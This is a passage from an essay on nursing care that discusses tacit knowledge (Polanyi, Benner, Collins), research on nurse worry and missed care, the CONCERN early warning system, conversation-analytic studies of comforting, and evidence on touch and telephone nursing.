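Julie Carman's case shows what happens when nobody does this work. She was badly hurt in a road accident on a cycling holiday in 2008 and expected to be back at work within three months. Three years and two emergency admissions later, she was still having treatment. She attributed this largely to everyday failures of communication. "Everyone was very kind to me but no one did anything," she said. This is only one patient's account, but it suggests that good nursing takes more than warmth.

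Allen would like nurses to define their profession by these organisational relationships instead of therapeutic ones. A master's student who read the book told her, "I am mad at you for this," because it had broken down her idea of what a nurse is, but the student couldn't find an argument against it. Allen herself, though, raises the concern that nurses who mediate between patients and the hospital may come to put the hospital's efficiency first.

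### Pugh's connective labour

Pugh's *The Last Human Job* (2024) studies the experience of being recognised by someone, which emotional labour and organising work both leave out. What she calls connective labour relies on empathy, spontaneity and "a mutual recognition of each other’s humanity". Hochschild's flight attendant can succeed at emotional labour without the passenger noticing her as a person, but connective labour needs both people to take part. It can also happen in a single meeting, so it is not quite relational work either.

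Pugh interviewed therapists, doctors and teachers, some of the people they served, and designers of AI systems. She also spent 300 hours observing clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory. According to La Vie des idées, she found that people connect by using their bodies, reading each other's emotions, giving and receiving, being spontaneous, and dealing with mistakes. The nurse who was twenty minutes late could have apologised, and on Pugh's account a good apology might have brought him closer to the patient than arriving on time would have.

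She also found that the setting matters a great deal. Organisations with a mission to help people in great need tend to exhaust their staff. Corporate ones count and monitor care so closely that there is little chance of a real bond. A third type gives professionals plenty of time with clients who can afford it. An English emergency department shares features of the first two, since it takes everyone who comes and tracks the time they spend there.

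In her review of the book for La Vie des idées, Cécile Thomé objects that Pugh views connective labour too positively. Politicians and salespeople also make others feel seen, but the book mentions this only in passing. The concept is also harder to apply to nursing because nurses were not among the main groups Pugh interviewed. In *Changing the narrative*, Rushton, Shneyder and Villarruel (2026) apply it to nurses, who they say do connective labour every day. That seems right, but this is an opinion article, and its examples are of nurse leaders dealing with committees, families and students.

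### Effects on patients' health

Pugh insists that connection has value in itself, beyond helping treatment go smoothly. Hospitals still have to decide how much staff time to give it, and they will want to know whether it helps patients get better. The evidence suggests a small benefit, but little of that evidence concerns ward nurses.

*The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (2014) pooled 13 randomised trials in which researchers changed how clinicians related to patients and measured results such as blood pressure and pain. On average, the groups differed by about a ninth of a standard deviation (d = 0.11, p = 0.02). If outcomes follow a bell curve, a typical patient in the better-relationship group did better than about 54 per cent of the comparison group; with no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. Effects in individual trials ranged from −0.23,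 which is harmful, to 0.66.

The review excluded trials in which one group had longer appointments. This sensibly separated the relationship from the time spent on it, but it means the pooled figure doesn't measure the effect of ten more minutes at the bedside, and time is what nurses say they lack. The review also excluded all mental health visits and did not count satisfaction or adherence to treatment as outcomes.

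A 2001 review by Di Blasi and colleagues leaves it unclear which part of a good relationship helps patients. *Healing in a Social Context* reports that they found 25 relevant trials and rated only 11 of them good or very good. Most tested the effect of giving patients information, and none changed emotional care alone. In four trials, clinicians combined information with warmth, and their patients seemed to do better than those who had a neutral consultation, but either the information or the warmth could have been responsible.

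*Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) combined 47 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between trust and outcomes. The association appeared in outcomes that patients rated themselves, but was essentially absent from objective measures. Trust may make patients feel better, or patients who feel better may come to trust whoever treated them.

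Van Erp and colleagues describe the results on whether continuity of nursing affects pressure ulcers, functional decline and readmissions as mixed and often inconclusive. They argue that such results are hard to interpret when nobody has measured how often patients saw the same nurse. If their hospital is typical, studies may be comparing very low continuity with slightly higher continuity.

Comforting patients can still be worthwhile when it doesn't speed their recovery. A woman who is less frightened in the half hour before her hip operation is better off for that half hour. Relieving fear is part of a hospital's purpose, and most of these studies were not designed to measure it.

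### What nurses leave undone

Building trust and getting to know patients are among the first things nurses cut back on when a ward is short of staff. Researchers call this missed care. *Missed nursing care*, a primer from the US government health agency AHRQ, defines it as needed care that nurses delay, only partly complete or don't do at all.

*Missed Care Prevalence and Associated Factors in Acute Care Settings* (Sarpong, Gent and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent count of missed care, pooled 45 studies with 139,454 nurses. Emotional support was missed in an estimated 33 per cent of cases, less often than help with walking (46 per cent) and mouth care (36 per cent). Understaffing was a major cause. The studies' results varied so widely that 33 per cent is best read as an average across very different places and questionnaires. The newest studies date from 2022.

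Estimates of how often nurses miss emotional care depend heavily on how the question is worded. Becker's Hospital Review's *86% of Nurses Leave Some Care Undone* reports that, in an English survey of nearly 3,000 nurses in 46 hospitals, 66 per cent said lack of time had led them to neglect comforting or talking to patients. *Association between nurse turnover and missed nursing care in acute care hospitals*, a survey of 196 South Korean nurses, gives a figure of 50.5 per cent for missed emotional support, but that includes everyone who said it was missed "occasionally". Only about 12 per cent of those to whom the question applied said "frequently" or "always".

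*Prevalence and Predictors of Missed Nursing Care in Greek Public Hospitals* (2026) reports a national survey of 676 staff. On a scale from 1 (never missed) to 5 (always missed), emotional support scored 2.57, while checking vital signs scored 1.55 and bedside glucose tests 1.35. Turning patients every two hours was missed most, at 3.48, even though it is easy to chart, so ease of charting alone does not explain which tasks nurses skip. They seem to skip work that takes a long time and can be omitted without visible harm before the end of the shift, which is usually true of comforting people.

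More recent figures point the same way, though they aren't very precise. Mass Insider (2026) carried a press release in May in which 81 per cent of nurses reported that understaffing left patients without adequate "comfort and assistance", a phrase that could cover emotional support or physical help such as getting to the toilet. In *Nursing Practice Environments and Professional and Care-Related Outcomes in Portuguese Emergency Services*, fewer than 7 per cent of nurses had finished all necessary care on their last shift, in both 2018 and 2022. Comforting patients and documenting care adequately were among the tasks they most often missed. When nurses on a busy shift don't comfort a patient, the records may therefore not show it.

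These surveys support the records argument's claim that work mostly stops when there is no time or staff for it, though "mostly" is too strong for many wards. They also rely on nurses' own reports. *Nurses' and older patients' perspectives on missed nursing care* also includes older patients' reports, which were less critical about listening than the nurses' surveys might suggest. On a scale where higher scores mean that something was missed more often, failure to listen to patients' questions or concerns scored only 1.43, while not being clear about which nurse was assigned to them scored 2.68.

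## Whether nurses know more than they can say

Surveys of missed care rely on nurses to report what they left undone, and most can. They find it harder to say how they do the work when they have time for it. Perhaps they have never had to explain it, but the capability argument depends on the stronger claim that nobody could explain it.

### Polanyi on knowing and telling

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others but usually can't say how they do it.

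Polanyi explains this in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People have focal awareness of what they are attending to, and subsidiary awareness of the clues they rely on while attending to it. A nurse who thinks a man looks ill is attending to him while relying on his colour, his breathing and the way he grips the sheet, perhaps without realising it. In another paper, Polanyi adds that focusing wholly on a clue destroys its meaning. If the nurse focused only on the man's hand, she would no longer see its grip as a sign of illness. People can therefore say what they are attending to, but they are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on.

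Polanyi's claim that we can know more than we can tell is weaker than many people who cite it think. It concerns what a person can tell while using the knowledge, and leaves open whether she could tell more later, with help. Polanyi discussed a new police method in which witnesses could put together a fair likeness of a suspect from a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. He accepted that this communicated much of what a witness knew, but she still couldn't say how she matched the nose she remembered to the one in the picture.

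### Benner's five stages

Patricia Benner brought a similar idea into nursing in *From Novice to Expert* (1984). She adapted a five-stage model of skill from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who had studied chess players and pilots.

A novice follows rules that require no experience, such as reporting a systolic blood pressure below 90. An advanced beginner has seen enough patients to recognise things that rules define badly, such as laboured breathing. A competent nurse, usually after two or three years in the same kind of job, plans ahead and decides which problems can wait. A proficient nurse sees the situation as a whole and notices at once when a patient isn't recovering as expected, but still has to work out what to do. An expert sees what to do as readily as she sees what is wrong, without consciously reasoning from a rule to an action.

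The stages describe a nurse in a particular kind of situation, so an expert in intensive care may be a beginner on a maternity ward. Benner and her colleagues later defined the expert's intuition as "a judgment without a rationale", a definition quoted in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015).

Benner's evidence came from interviews and observation, including nurses' own accounts of memorable cases. Such accounts convey well what expertise is like, but they are a poor guide to how often nurses' judgements are right, because a nurse is more likely to remember the night she knew a patient was about to collapse than the nights when she felt equally sure and the patient was fine.

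### Three kinds of tacit knowledge in one skill

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that "tacit" covers three kinds of knowledge, which he called relational, somatic and collective. A nurse uses all three when putting a cannula, a thin tube for fluids and drugs, into the arm of a man who is afraid of needles.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because of the relationship between them. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that the other person doesn't know. The nurse knows that this man's left arm is better for the needle than his right, that he fainted last time, and that he would rather she didn't count down, and she could write all of this in a note. Some relational knowledge is also easier to show than to describe. A student standing beside the nurse understands "that vein, the one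 that bounces", but a colleague who reads it the next day can't tell which vein she meant.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. A nurse inserting a cannula feels a slight give as the needle enters the vein, and lowers the angle. Collins's own example is balancing on a bicycle, which people learn without knowing the physics. In principle, someone could write this knowledge down. Engineers can measure the force and the angle, and they have built robots that draw blood. But reading the measurements would not teach a student to insert a cannula, because human hands learn by practice. A language-based system can't insert one however complete the description, because it has no hands.

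Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living in one. Collins contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding it in traffic, which requires a sense of what drivers in that city expect. The nurse has to judge whether to joke about the needle, whether to mention the man's fear in front of his son, and how long she can chat before it seems like stalling. The right answers differ between a village clinic and a military hospital, and they change over the years. She could write down any one of them, such as "don't joke about it in front of the son", but somebody would still have to judge when that rule applies, and a second rule for that would raise the same problem. Collins regards this as the strong kind of tacit knowledge, which nobody knows how to write down in general or build into a machine that has no place in a society.

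Collective knowledge is therefore the best candidate for the kind of knowledge the capability argument depends on. But text can show this knowledge even when nobody has described it, as letters of condolence do. Large language models write polite and kind sentences, so they have learned at least the part of it that shows in text.

Collins's own career also supports this. He spent years talking with physicists who study gravitational waves but never did the physics himself. When he answered technical questions in writing, judges from the field could not reliably tell his answers from a physicist's. He calls this ability interactional expertise. But he learned from people who could correct him, while a language model learns mostly from what people have already written. And being able to talk as nurses do about fear of needles does not guarantee a good judgement about this man and his son.

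### The dispute over intuition

In 1993 a critic named English, writing from the standpoint of cognitive psychology, objected that Benner had not defined expertise or intuition in testable terms. English thought that ordinary accounts of memory and thinking might explain what Benner called intuition. Philip Darbyshire defended Benner the following year against what he saw as a "positivist" attack, meaning one that counts only measurable things as knowledge. Benner had set out to describe what skilled practice is like for the person doing it, so on this defence demanding a measurement is a mistake.

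Paley (1996), in *Intuition and expertise*, examined Darbyshire's reply without trying to evaluate Benner's work directly. He treated the exchange as an example of a wider split in nursing theory between "science" and "phenomenology", the study of experience as people have it. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. A nurse may be right that she was not aware of any reasoning, even if her brain was matching the patient against hundreds of others. But if Benner described only the experience of knowing, as Darbyshire's defence implies, her description can't establish that experts are usually right, or that nobody could ever explain how they do it.

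Gobet and Chassy (2008), in *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing*, discuss evidence for and against Benner's theory, then propose one that links perception closely to conscious problem solving. Their approach grew out of research on chess. Strong players have learned to recognise thousands of groupings of pieces. A grouping suggests a move, which the player then checks by calculation. On this view, a nurse's sudden certainty is the recognition of a pattern she has met before, and she goes on thinking afterwards. Her knowledge could still be tacit in Polanyi's sense, because she may not know what the pattern consists of. Psychologists could nevertheless study it like any other memory.

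Benner's defenders can answer that she never said experts stop thinking. In a 1987 article, she and Christine Tanner included both pattern recognition and "deliberative rationality", by which they meant stepping back to question a first impression, among the aspects of intuitive judgement. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can break an expert's perception into parts. Benner doubts it, since the meaning of a cue depends on the whole situation, whereas Gobet and Chassy expect that it can be done.

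The five-stage model also has the weakness of leaving out most of what experts owe to book learning. An expert who thinks that a patient "looks septic" is using the concept of sepsis, which she learned from teachers and textbooks. Without it, she might see the same grey face and not know which danger to suspect.

### Scoring worry

Nurse worry is a good test of these ideas, because a patient's condition soon shows whether the nurse was right. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a group of clinicians who come quickly when a patient on an ordinary ward deteriorates. Staff usually call the team because of abnormal vital signs, but some hospitals also let nurses call because they are worried.

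Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on two medical and two surgical units of an American hospital to rate their worry about patients from 0 to 4. About 150 staff helped to design the scale, called the Worry Factor, in focus groups. A score of 0 or 1 means the nurse doesn't think the patient is deteriorating, and scores from 2 to 4 indicate increasing worry. Nurses scored each patient at the start of a shift and again whenever their view changed, without having to give reasons. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts, each being one patient during one shift.

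Nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations by giving a score of 3 or 4, or a score of 2 and asking a doctor or another senior clinician to come. Three reviewers who had not treated the patient then assessed each case without seeing the score. In 380 cases (77 per cent), at least two of the three agreed that the patient was deteriorating.

Worry also predicted transfers to intensive care within 24 hours. A score of 3 or 4 was 17.8 times as common among patients who were then transferred as among those who weren't, and a score of 4 alone was 40.4 times as common. These likelihood ratios are high, but transfers were rare. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the ordinary risk at 0.15 per cent a day, rising to 2.6 per cent after a score of 3 or 4 and 5.8 per cent after a 4. Even among the patients who worried nurses most, the great majority did not go to intensive care the next day.

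A nurse's worry may bring about the transfer. When worry rose to 4 during a shift, nurses called a clinician in 98 per cent of cases, and the clinician came to the bedside in 43 per cent. A persuasive nurse could get some patients transferred even if the worry was groundless. The reviewers' verdicts are better evidence because the reviewers didn't know the score, although they could read the patient's record and so would have seen what happened next.

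Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, studied 4,634 calls to the rapid response team at a private hospital in São Paulo. Worry was the only reason for 1,263 of them; the patients' vital signs had not yet reached the threshold for a call. The intensive care doctors who answered these calls moved 40 per cent of the patients to intensive care, compared with 50 per cent after calls prompted by abnormal vital signs alone. Perhaps worried nurses called early enough to prevent some transfers, or their patients were less ill to begin with.

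In the American study, reviewers confirmed 68 per cent of the events flagged by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79 per cent of those flagged by nurses with more. Benner would expect this difference, but so would Gobet and Chassy, as would anyone who thinks people improve with practice. The percentages also reflect only false alarms, not how many deteriorations each group missed.

For 611 patient-shifts, a senior nurse also scored the patient separately, and the two nurses agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But nurses rated nearly everybody 0 or 1 at the start of a shift, so if the 611 were typical, two nurses scoring at random in those proportions would have agreed about as often.

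Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate intuition from conscious analysis. A nurse who wrote 3 might have been unable to say why, or might have had four good reasons but not been asked for them. The study shows that the judgement is usually sound but can't establish that it is tacit.

### Breaking worry into signs

If researchers could list what makes nurses worry, less of it would be tacit. Douw and colleagues tried to make such a list by reviewing 18 studies of nurses on general wards. They collected 170 descriptions, merged synonyms to get 37 signs and symptoms, and sorted these into ten indicators. Seven are changes that another clinician could look for: breathing, circulation, temperature, mental state, agitation, pain, and a recovery that isn't going as expected. The eighth is the patient saying that they feel unwell. The ninth is the nurse's subjective observation,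 such as "a look in the eyes, like a gaze". The tenth is knowing without a rationale, which includes gut feelings and being unable to say exactly what is wrong.

Nurses as a group can say a great deal about what worries them. One described a patient as "porcelain pale", and others mentioned patients who pressed the buzzer more often or couldn't get comfortable. Still, 11 of the 18 studies reported knowing without a rationale, and no indicator was reported by more. All 11 were among the 13 studies that explored nurses' own accounts. The other five analysed calls that nurses had made to rapid response teams because of worry, and none recorded knowing without a rationale. Nurses have good reason to leave a gut feeling out of a call to a doctor and mention signs such as the patient's breathing instead.

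*When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 22 articles, describes worry as both intuitive and deductive, and finds that it starts from knowing the patient. A usually boisterous man who has gone quiet is alarming only to someone who has met him before, and on many wards few nurses have. The articles also describe nurses who kept a worry to themselves because they feared being wrong or expected a doctor to dismiss it. In Collins's terms this is relational knowledge, because the nurse could say it but doesn't think anyone will listen.

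Douw and colleagues later built a scale, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score, from nine of the ten indicators. They dropped "knowing without a rationale" and kept the nurse's subjective observation. Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024) report in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* that the scale predicts unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths well, though nurses may interpret its indicators in different ways. The scale works rather like the police collection of noses and mouths. A nurse can pick "does not look good" from a list, and others can then use her answer, but she may still be unable to say what "not good" looks like.

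The Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale, which Belgian researchers published in 2023, breaks the judgement down further. Nurses rate features such as facial expression, gaze and skin colour as absent, present or very present. Zhao and colleagues fairly object that nothing objective separates "present" from "very present", and that changes in skin colour are harder to see in Black patients. But they also cite Benner's view that intuition is a judgement without a rationale, and if that is literally true, better definitions would never satisfy them.

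Hospital staff sometimes convey worry in writing without using a scale. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* (2023) describes software that reads the short messages staff send one another. Using only the wording of the messages, it identified 62 per cent of deteriorations within three hours of the event. In one message, the sender asked a colleague to come and see a patient with tremors, and admitted not knowing whether anxiety was the cause. The request conveyed the sender's worry even though the sender couldn't explain what was wrong.

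### Inferring worry from charting

A hospital can also detect worry that a nurse never expresses. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, "when nurses are concerned about a patient, they change how they measure the patient." An uneasy nurse may, for example, take a patient's blood pressure an hour early. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* summarises a 2013 study which found that patients who died had six to ten more vital signs recorded over 48 hours than patients who survived.

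*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) explains how CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, turns such habits into a warning. The software tracks how often nurses record each vital sign and whether they do so at unusual times, but does not use the readings themselves. It also tracks optional comments, doses nurses withhold, and topics in nursing notes, including general concern. From these it calculates the patient's risk and displays it as green, yellow or red.

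The designers needed nurses to interpret some of the patterns. Comments on oxygen readings turned out to be a strong signal, and nurses explained that they add one when they keep having to turn up a patient's oxygen to hold the reading at a normal level. The number in the chart looks fine, and only the comment shows how much effort it takes to keep it there.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the software in four American hospitals and published the final results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 74 units either to show doctors and nurses the coloured score or to continue usual care. The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems and included 60,893 hospital stays. It excluded patients in palliative care and those with orders not to resuscitate.

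According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55 per cent of patients died in the units with the display, against 0.95 per cent in the others. That is one death fewer for every 250 patients. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the risk of death at any given moment was 35.6 per cent lower. Patients also went home sooner, after an average of 6.6 days instead of 7.2. The trial report gives this as an 11.2 per cent reduction, although its averages and adjusted ratio both imply about 8.6 per cent.

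Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9 per cent. This increase probably explains part of the benefit, since doctors who act sooner will move more patients while treatment can still help. Peter Liu, who summarised the trial for other doctors, advises hospitals to add intensive care capacity before they adopt the system.

The analysis counted a death only if it was the first serious event in a patient's stay, so the death figures exclude someone who went to intensive care and died there a week later. A follow-up analysis listed by Columbia University makes it unlikely that the display merely caused deaths to go uncounted. Among 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer to intensive care, fewer patients died if they had come from a unit with the display.

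The trial also compared care with and without the display, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from nurses' concern. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, which used the records of 63,285 patients in American intensive care units to predict deaths and cardiac arrests 12 hours ahead. When they used a standard score based on vital signs, 12 per cent of the alarms were correct. This rose to 19 per cent when they used only how often nurses charted, and to 26 per cent when they used both. Even the combined model missed 72 per cent of the patients who deteriorated, but the frequency of charting clearly added information that the vital signs lacked.

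Worry may not be the only reason for the extra readings, since nurses also take more when a doctor orders them or when hospital rules require them for very ill patients. CONCERN is meant to allow for this by looking for charting beyond the required minimum, but the simpler model that Wan and colleagues tested could not distinguish readings prompted by a nurse's hunch from those ordered by a doctor.

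### Why comforting is different

When a nurse writes down a score of 3 or takes an extra blood pressure reading in the night, other people can make good use of her judgement even if she never explains it. Records can therefore contain tacit knowledge, and software can use it. CONCERN, for example, learned from what nurses did and what happened to their patients. This weakens the capability argument wherever it assumes that a machine can learn only what someone has explained.

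Noticing that somebody is afraid is one part of comforting them, and it resembles worry. A nurse could score a patient's fear from 0 to 4, and researchers could compare the score with what the patient said. Software might also learn to infer fear, perhaps from a patient asking the same question twice.

But noticing fear doesn't relieve it. A nurse's worry has largely served its purpose once it reaches someone who can treat the patient, and a doctor who reads a 4 can order tests without knowing what the nurse saw. If the nurse on the surgical ward had written "fear: 4", someone would still have had to sit down with the woman and decide whether to ask about her husband. A rapid response team has a standard set of things to do when it arrives, but there is no equivalent for a frightened patient, since what calms one person may irritate another.

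Comforting is also harder to check than a nurse's worry. When a nurse worries about a patient, reviewers can usually tell from the chart whether the patient got worse over the next day or so. But they couldn't tell from "Anxious, reassured" whether the reassurance had worked. They would have to ask the woman, and her answer might depend partly on who had comforted her.

CONCERN also depends on bedside nurses being worried about their patients. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti said the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses". The software passes on their judgement sooner and to more people, but it has not learned to look at a patient and see that something is wrong. A similar system for comfort might detect which patients nurses kept going back to see, and it would stop working if those visits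 stopped.

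## What a transcript of care keeps and loses

Reviewers would learn more from a recording of the nurse and the frightened woman on the surgical ward than from "Anxious, reassured". They could hear what he said, how soon he said it and how she answered. How much of this anyone else learned would depend on how someone transcribed the recording.

### One exchange in three versions

The table shows a few seconds of that invented case in three forms, starting when the woman asks a second time how long she will be asleep.

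| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Chart entry | Anxious, reassured. |
| Plain transcript | "How long will I be asleep?" "About two hours. I'll be on the ward when you come back." "My husband had an operation here. He had a bad time." "Did he?" |
| Conversation analyst's transcript | "How long will I be aslee:p?" (0.9) "About two ↓hours. (0.6) I'll be on the ward ⌈when you come back.⌉" ⌊"My husb-"⌋ (1.4) "My husband had an operation here. .hhh He had a ba:d time." (0.5) "°Did he.°" |

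The third version uses a simplified form of the notation that Gail Jefferson devised for conversation analysis, the close study of recorded everyday talk. Numbers give the length of silences in seconds, colons mark stretched sounds, and the arrow marks a fall in pitch. Half-brackets enclose words that two people speak at once. The dash shows that the woman broke off, ".hhh" is an audible breath in, and degree signs enclose quiet speech.

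The chart entry records the nurse's judgement that the woman was anxious. Both transcripts lack this judgement, and nobody in them mentions fear. A colleague with only ten seconds to read might well prefer the chart.

The plain transcript adds the nurse's promise and the likely reason for the woman's fear, but it makes the conversation look easier than it was. In the analyst's version, she starts to mention her husband while the nurse is still talking, gives up, and tries again after 1.4 seconds of silence. If the nurse had filled that gap with a cheerful remark about the anaesthetist, she might have kept the story to herself. Staying quiet may have been the most useful thing he did, and he probably wouldn't remember doing it.

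None of the versions mentions the chair or his hand on her wrist. An analyst with a video could add them, although *Nurses and the disabled child’s perspective in the anaesthesia procedure preparation process* notes that nursing researchers have seldom analysed gesture and touch alongside speech. The symbols are also approximate, and *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians*, which uses them, acknowledges that they can't accurately capture pitch, loudness or the length of sounds.

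Better transcription symbols would not reveal why the nurse waited, or whether the woman felt less afraid afterwards. Conversation analysts mostly avoid guessing at feelings. They assume that each speaker's words show how that speaker understood what came just before, so they would judge the nurse's answer by what the woman did next. She went on to talk about her husband, which suggests that she thought the nurse was willing to listen, but she could still have been terrified.

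### How closely researchers have described comforting

In *Sounds of comfort in the trauma center*, Proctor, Morse and Khonsari (1996) analysed videotapes of nurses talking to 29 distressed patients. They identified a "comfort talk" register, a way of speaking used in a particular situation, as baby talk is used with infants. It combined particular wording and grammar with particular patterns of intonation. Nurses used it only with patients, and adjusted it for children.

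Nurses used comfort talk to help patients "hold on", to get information for assessing them, to exchange information about procedures, and to let them know that somebody cared. The second and third are clinical tasks that a chart would probably mention, and the nurses did them in the same register as the comforting.

Morse and colleagues also studied how clinicians behave while inserting a nasogastric tube, which goes through the nose into the stomach. Relias Media's *Comforting the Patient Speeds Nasogastric Tube Insertion* describes how they searched videotapes of 193 trauma cases and found 32 in which the patient was conscious for the procedure. Some clinicians concentrated on the tube and said little beyond commands, some put the patient's comfort first, and some focused mainly on the tube while also attending to comfort. People who watched the tapes agreed on how to classify the behaviour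 more than 80 per cent of the time, so outsiders could recognise a comforting style. The study linked comforting to faster insertion, but the clinicians had chosen their own styles, and a patient who is easy to treat may also be easy to comfort.

Wu (2021), in *Empathy in nurse-patient interaction*, analysed 230 minutes of conversation between six nurses and 14 patients in two Chinese hospitals. In one exchange, a woman says she is very scared of her operation the next day. The nurse tells her that the surgeon is skilful, then adds that the department operated successfully on 300 similar patients last year. After half a second, the woman answers that in that case she won't worry.

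Wu regards the woman's answer as a sign that the reassurance worked. It may have, but she could also have been answering out of politeness, and the published transcript marks pauses but not pitch, so readers can't tell whether she sounded relieved or resigned. The nurse never asked what she was afraid of. The same figures might have done little to reassure the woman on the surgical ward, whose husband had had a bad time in that hospital. Wu acknowledges that the method can't link what nurses say to outcomes such as patients' satisfaction.

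Close study can also reveal uses for talk that trainers discourage. British guidance tells staff to use an older patient's preferred form of address, and trainers often warn against "darling" and "my love". Bridgstock, Pilnick and colleagues (2024), in *‘Alright my lovely’*, found such terms in 29 of 85 recordings of staff caring for people with dementia in two UK hospitals. Staff used them when they asked a patient to repeat something, moved a patient's body or contradicted what a patient believed. One man was distressed because he thought he would have to become prime minister. A healthcare assistant called him "sweetheart" while telling him she wasn't trying to get him into the government, and he continued to tell her his worries.

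The same word failed with a woman whom two nurses were holding while a doctor inserted a cannula. She had protested repeatedly and wanted it off, and she objected to "sweetheart" in particular. Bridgstock and colleagues suggest that the word softens an instruction or a disagreement if staff also respond to the patient's concern, but may not help if they override it. This is a fairly precise account of something a nurse might attribute to instinct. It may not apply everywhere, since all the patients were White and most spoke English as their first language.

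Together these studies are strong evidence that outsiders with a recording and enough time can describe much of how nurses comfort people, including details the nurses may not have noticed. These descriptions take too long to produce for any ward to chart this way.

### Describing a skill and performing it

A person can know exactly what "sweetheart" does in a conversation and still sound false when saying it. Nurses learned to comfort people long before anyone transcribed them, and reading a transcript isn't enough to learn how. The capability argument sometimes gets its force from treating describing a skill and passing it on as the same problem. It then assumes that a skill nobody can describe can't be passed on, and that a full description would be enough to teach it.

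In *Conversation Analysis Based Simulation (CABS)*, Pilnick, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) tried to turn descriptions of care into scenes that trainees could act out. They filmed 41 encounters between staff and patients with dementia on two English wards, and looked for points where conversations repeatedly ran into trouble, such as a patient refusing a drink or a member of staff trying to leave. They compared what staff did at those points and built a course around the approaches that worked better. Professional actors played the patients, and might refuse a sip of water two or three times so that the trainee had to try another way of asking.

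Forty-four staff attended both days of the course, a month apart. Raters watched short clips without knowing which came from before the training, and they confirmed that staff had changed how they ended an encounter. Ending an encounter was only one of the areas taught, and the study had no comparison group.

Some staff said the videos helped them recognise skills they had been using without noticing. They could then explain to colleagues why those skills worked. Their knowledge had been tacit in Polanyi's sense, and it became easier to put into words once somebody had recorded and analysed it.

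However, the descriptions were not enough by themselves. The actors, who learn parts from scripts for a living, reported needing the written scenario, the detailed transcript and the video before they could play a patient convincingly. The trainees needed practice and feedback, though most presumably talked to patients every day.

A language-based system can easily word a kind reply, but it also has to judge what to say and when. A voice agent could copy the nurse's 1.4-second silence just as easily, but the same silence might seem cold to another patient, and over the telephone it might sound like a dropped call.

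### What touch adds

Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health*, pooled 137 studies that compared touch with no touch. In the 85 studies of adults and children, touch improved outcomes by about half a standard deviation. The effect was somewhat larger for pain (0.69) and for anxiety felt at the time (0.64), the two problems a surgical patient is most likely to have.

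Some of the studies used objects or robots in place of people. For physical outcomes, the source of the touch made little difference: the effect size was 0.56 for objects and robots and 0.51 for humans. For mental health, human touch had a larger effect, 0.58 compared with 0.34. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a typical person touched by a human had better mental health than about 72 per cent of those who had no touch, compared with about 63 per cent for a typical person touched by an object or robot.

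That gap would support the capability argument, but the evidence for it is weak. Packheiser and colleagues ran many tests without correcting for their number, and they warn that this difference barely reached significance. The gap may also be due to the absence of bare skin. When people touched other people, skin-to-skin contact seemed to help mental health more than touch without it, though that result fell just short of significance. Warm artificial skin might therefore close part of the gap. But they also note that whether people find a touch pleasant depends partly on how human it seems, and better materials might not change that.

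Adults benefited as much from the touch of a health professional (0.50) as from that of a partner, relative or friend (0.51). A stranger's touch can apparently give a good deal of comfort, at least when the person has agreed to a treatment and knows what to expect.

Few of these studies resemble what happened on the surgical ward. Most of the adults had massage, the median session lasted 20 minutes, and very few sessions lasted less than five. Participants also knew whether anyone was touching them, so their expectations could have inflated the benefits. There is less evidence on briefer touch by nurses, and it often comes from the nurses themselves. *How the hemotherapy nursing team perceives touch during the transfusion procedure* draws on observation and interviews with 25 nursing staff in Rio de Janeiro and concludes that touch helps patients emotionally during a transfusion. That is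 plausible, but the interviews did not include patients.

### Comforting people by telephone

Telephone nurses cannot see or touch the people they comfort, so their work is a hard test of the view that comfort depends on physical presence. In *Continuities in caring?*, Waddington and Weir (2008) studied emotional labour in an NHS Direct call centre and found that caring without face-to-face contact was central to how the nurses saw their work.

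For *‘Your ears become your eyes’*, Pettinari and Jessopp (2001) interviewed the nurses at an NHS Direct site just before it opened and again six months later. The nurses were new to telephone work, but by the second interview they had found ways to help callers describe more precisely what the nurses couldn't see, and had adapted how they gave reassurance and built trust. They worked these methods out as they went along, using what they knew from earlier jobs.

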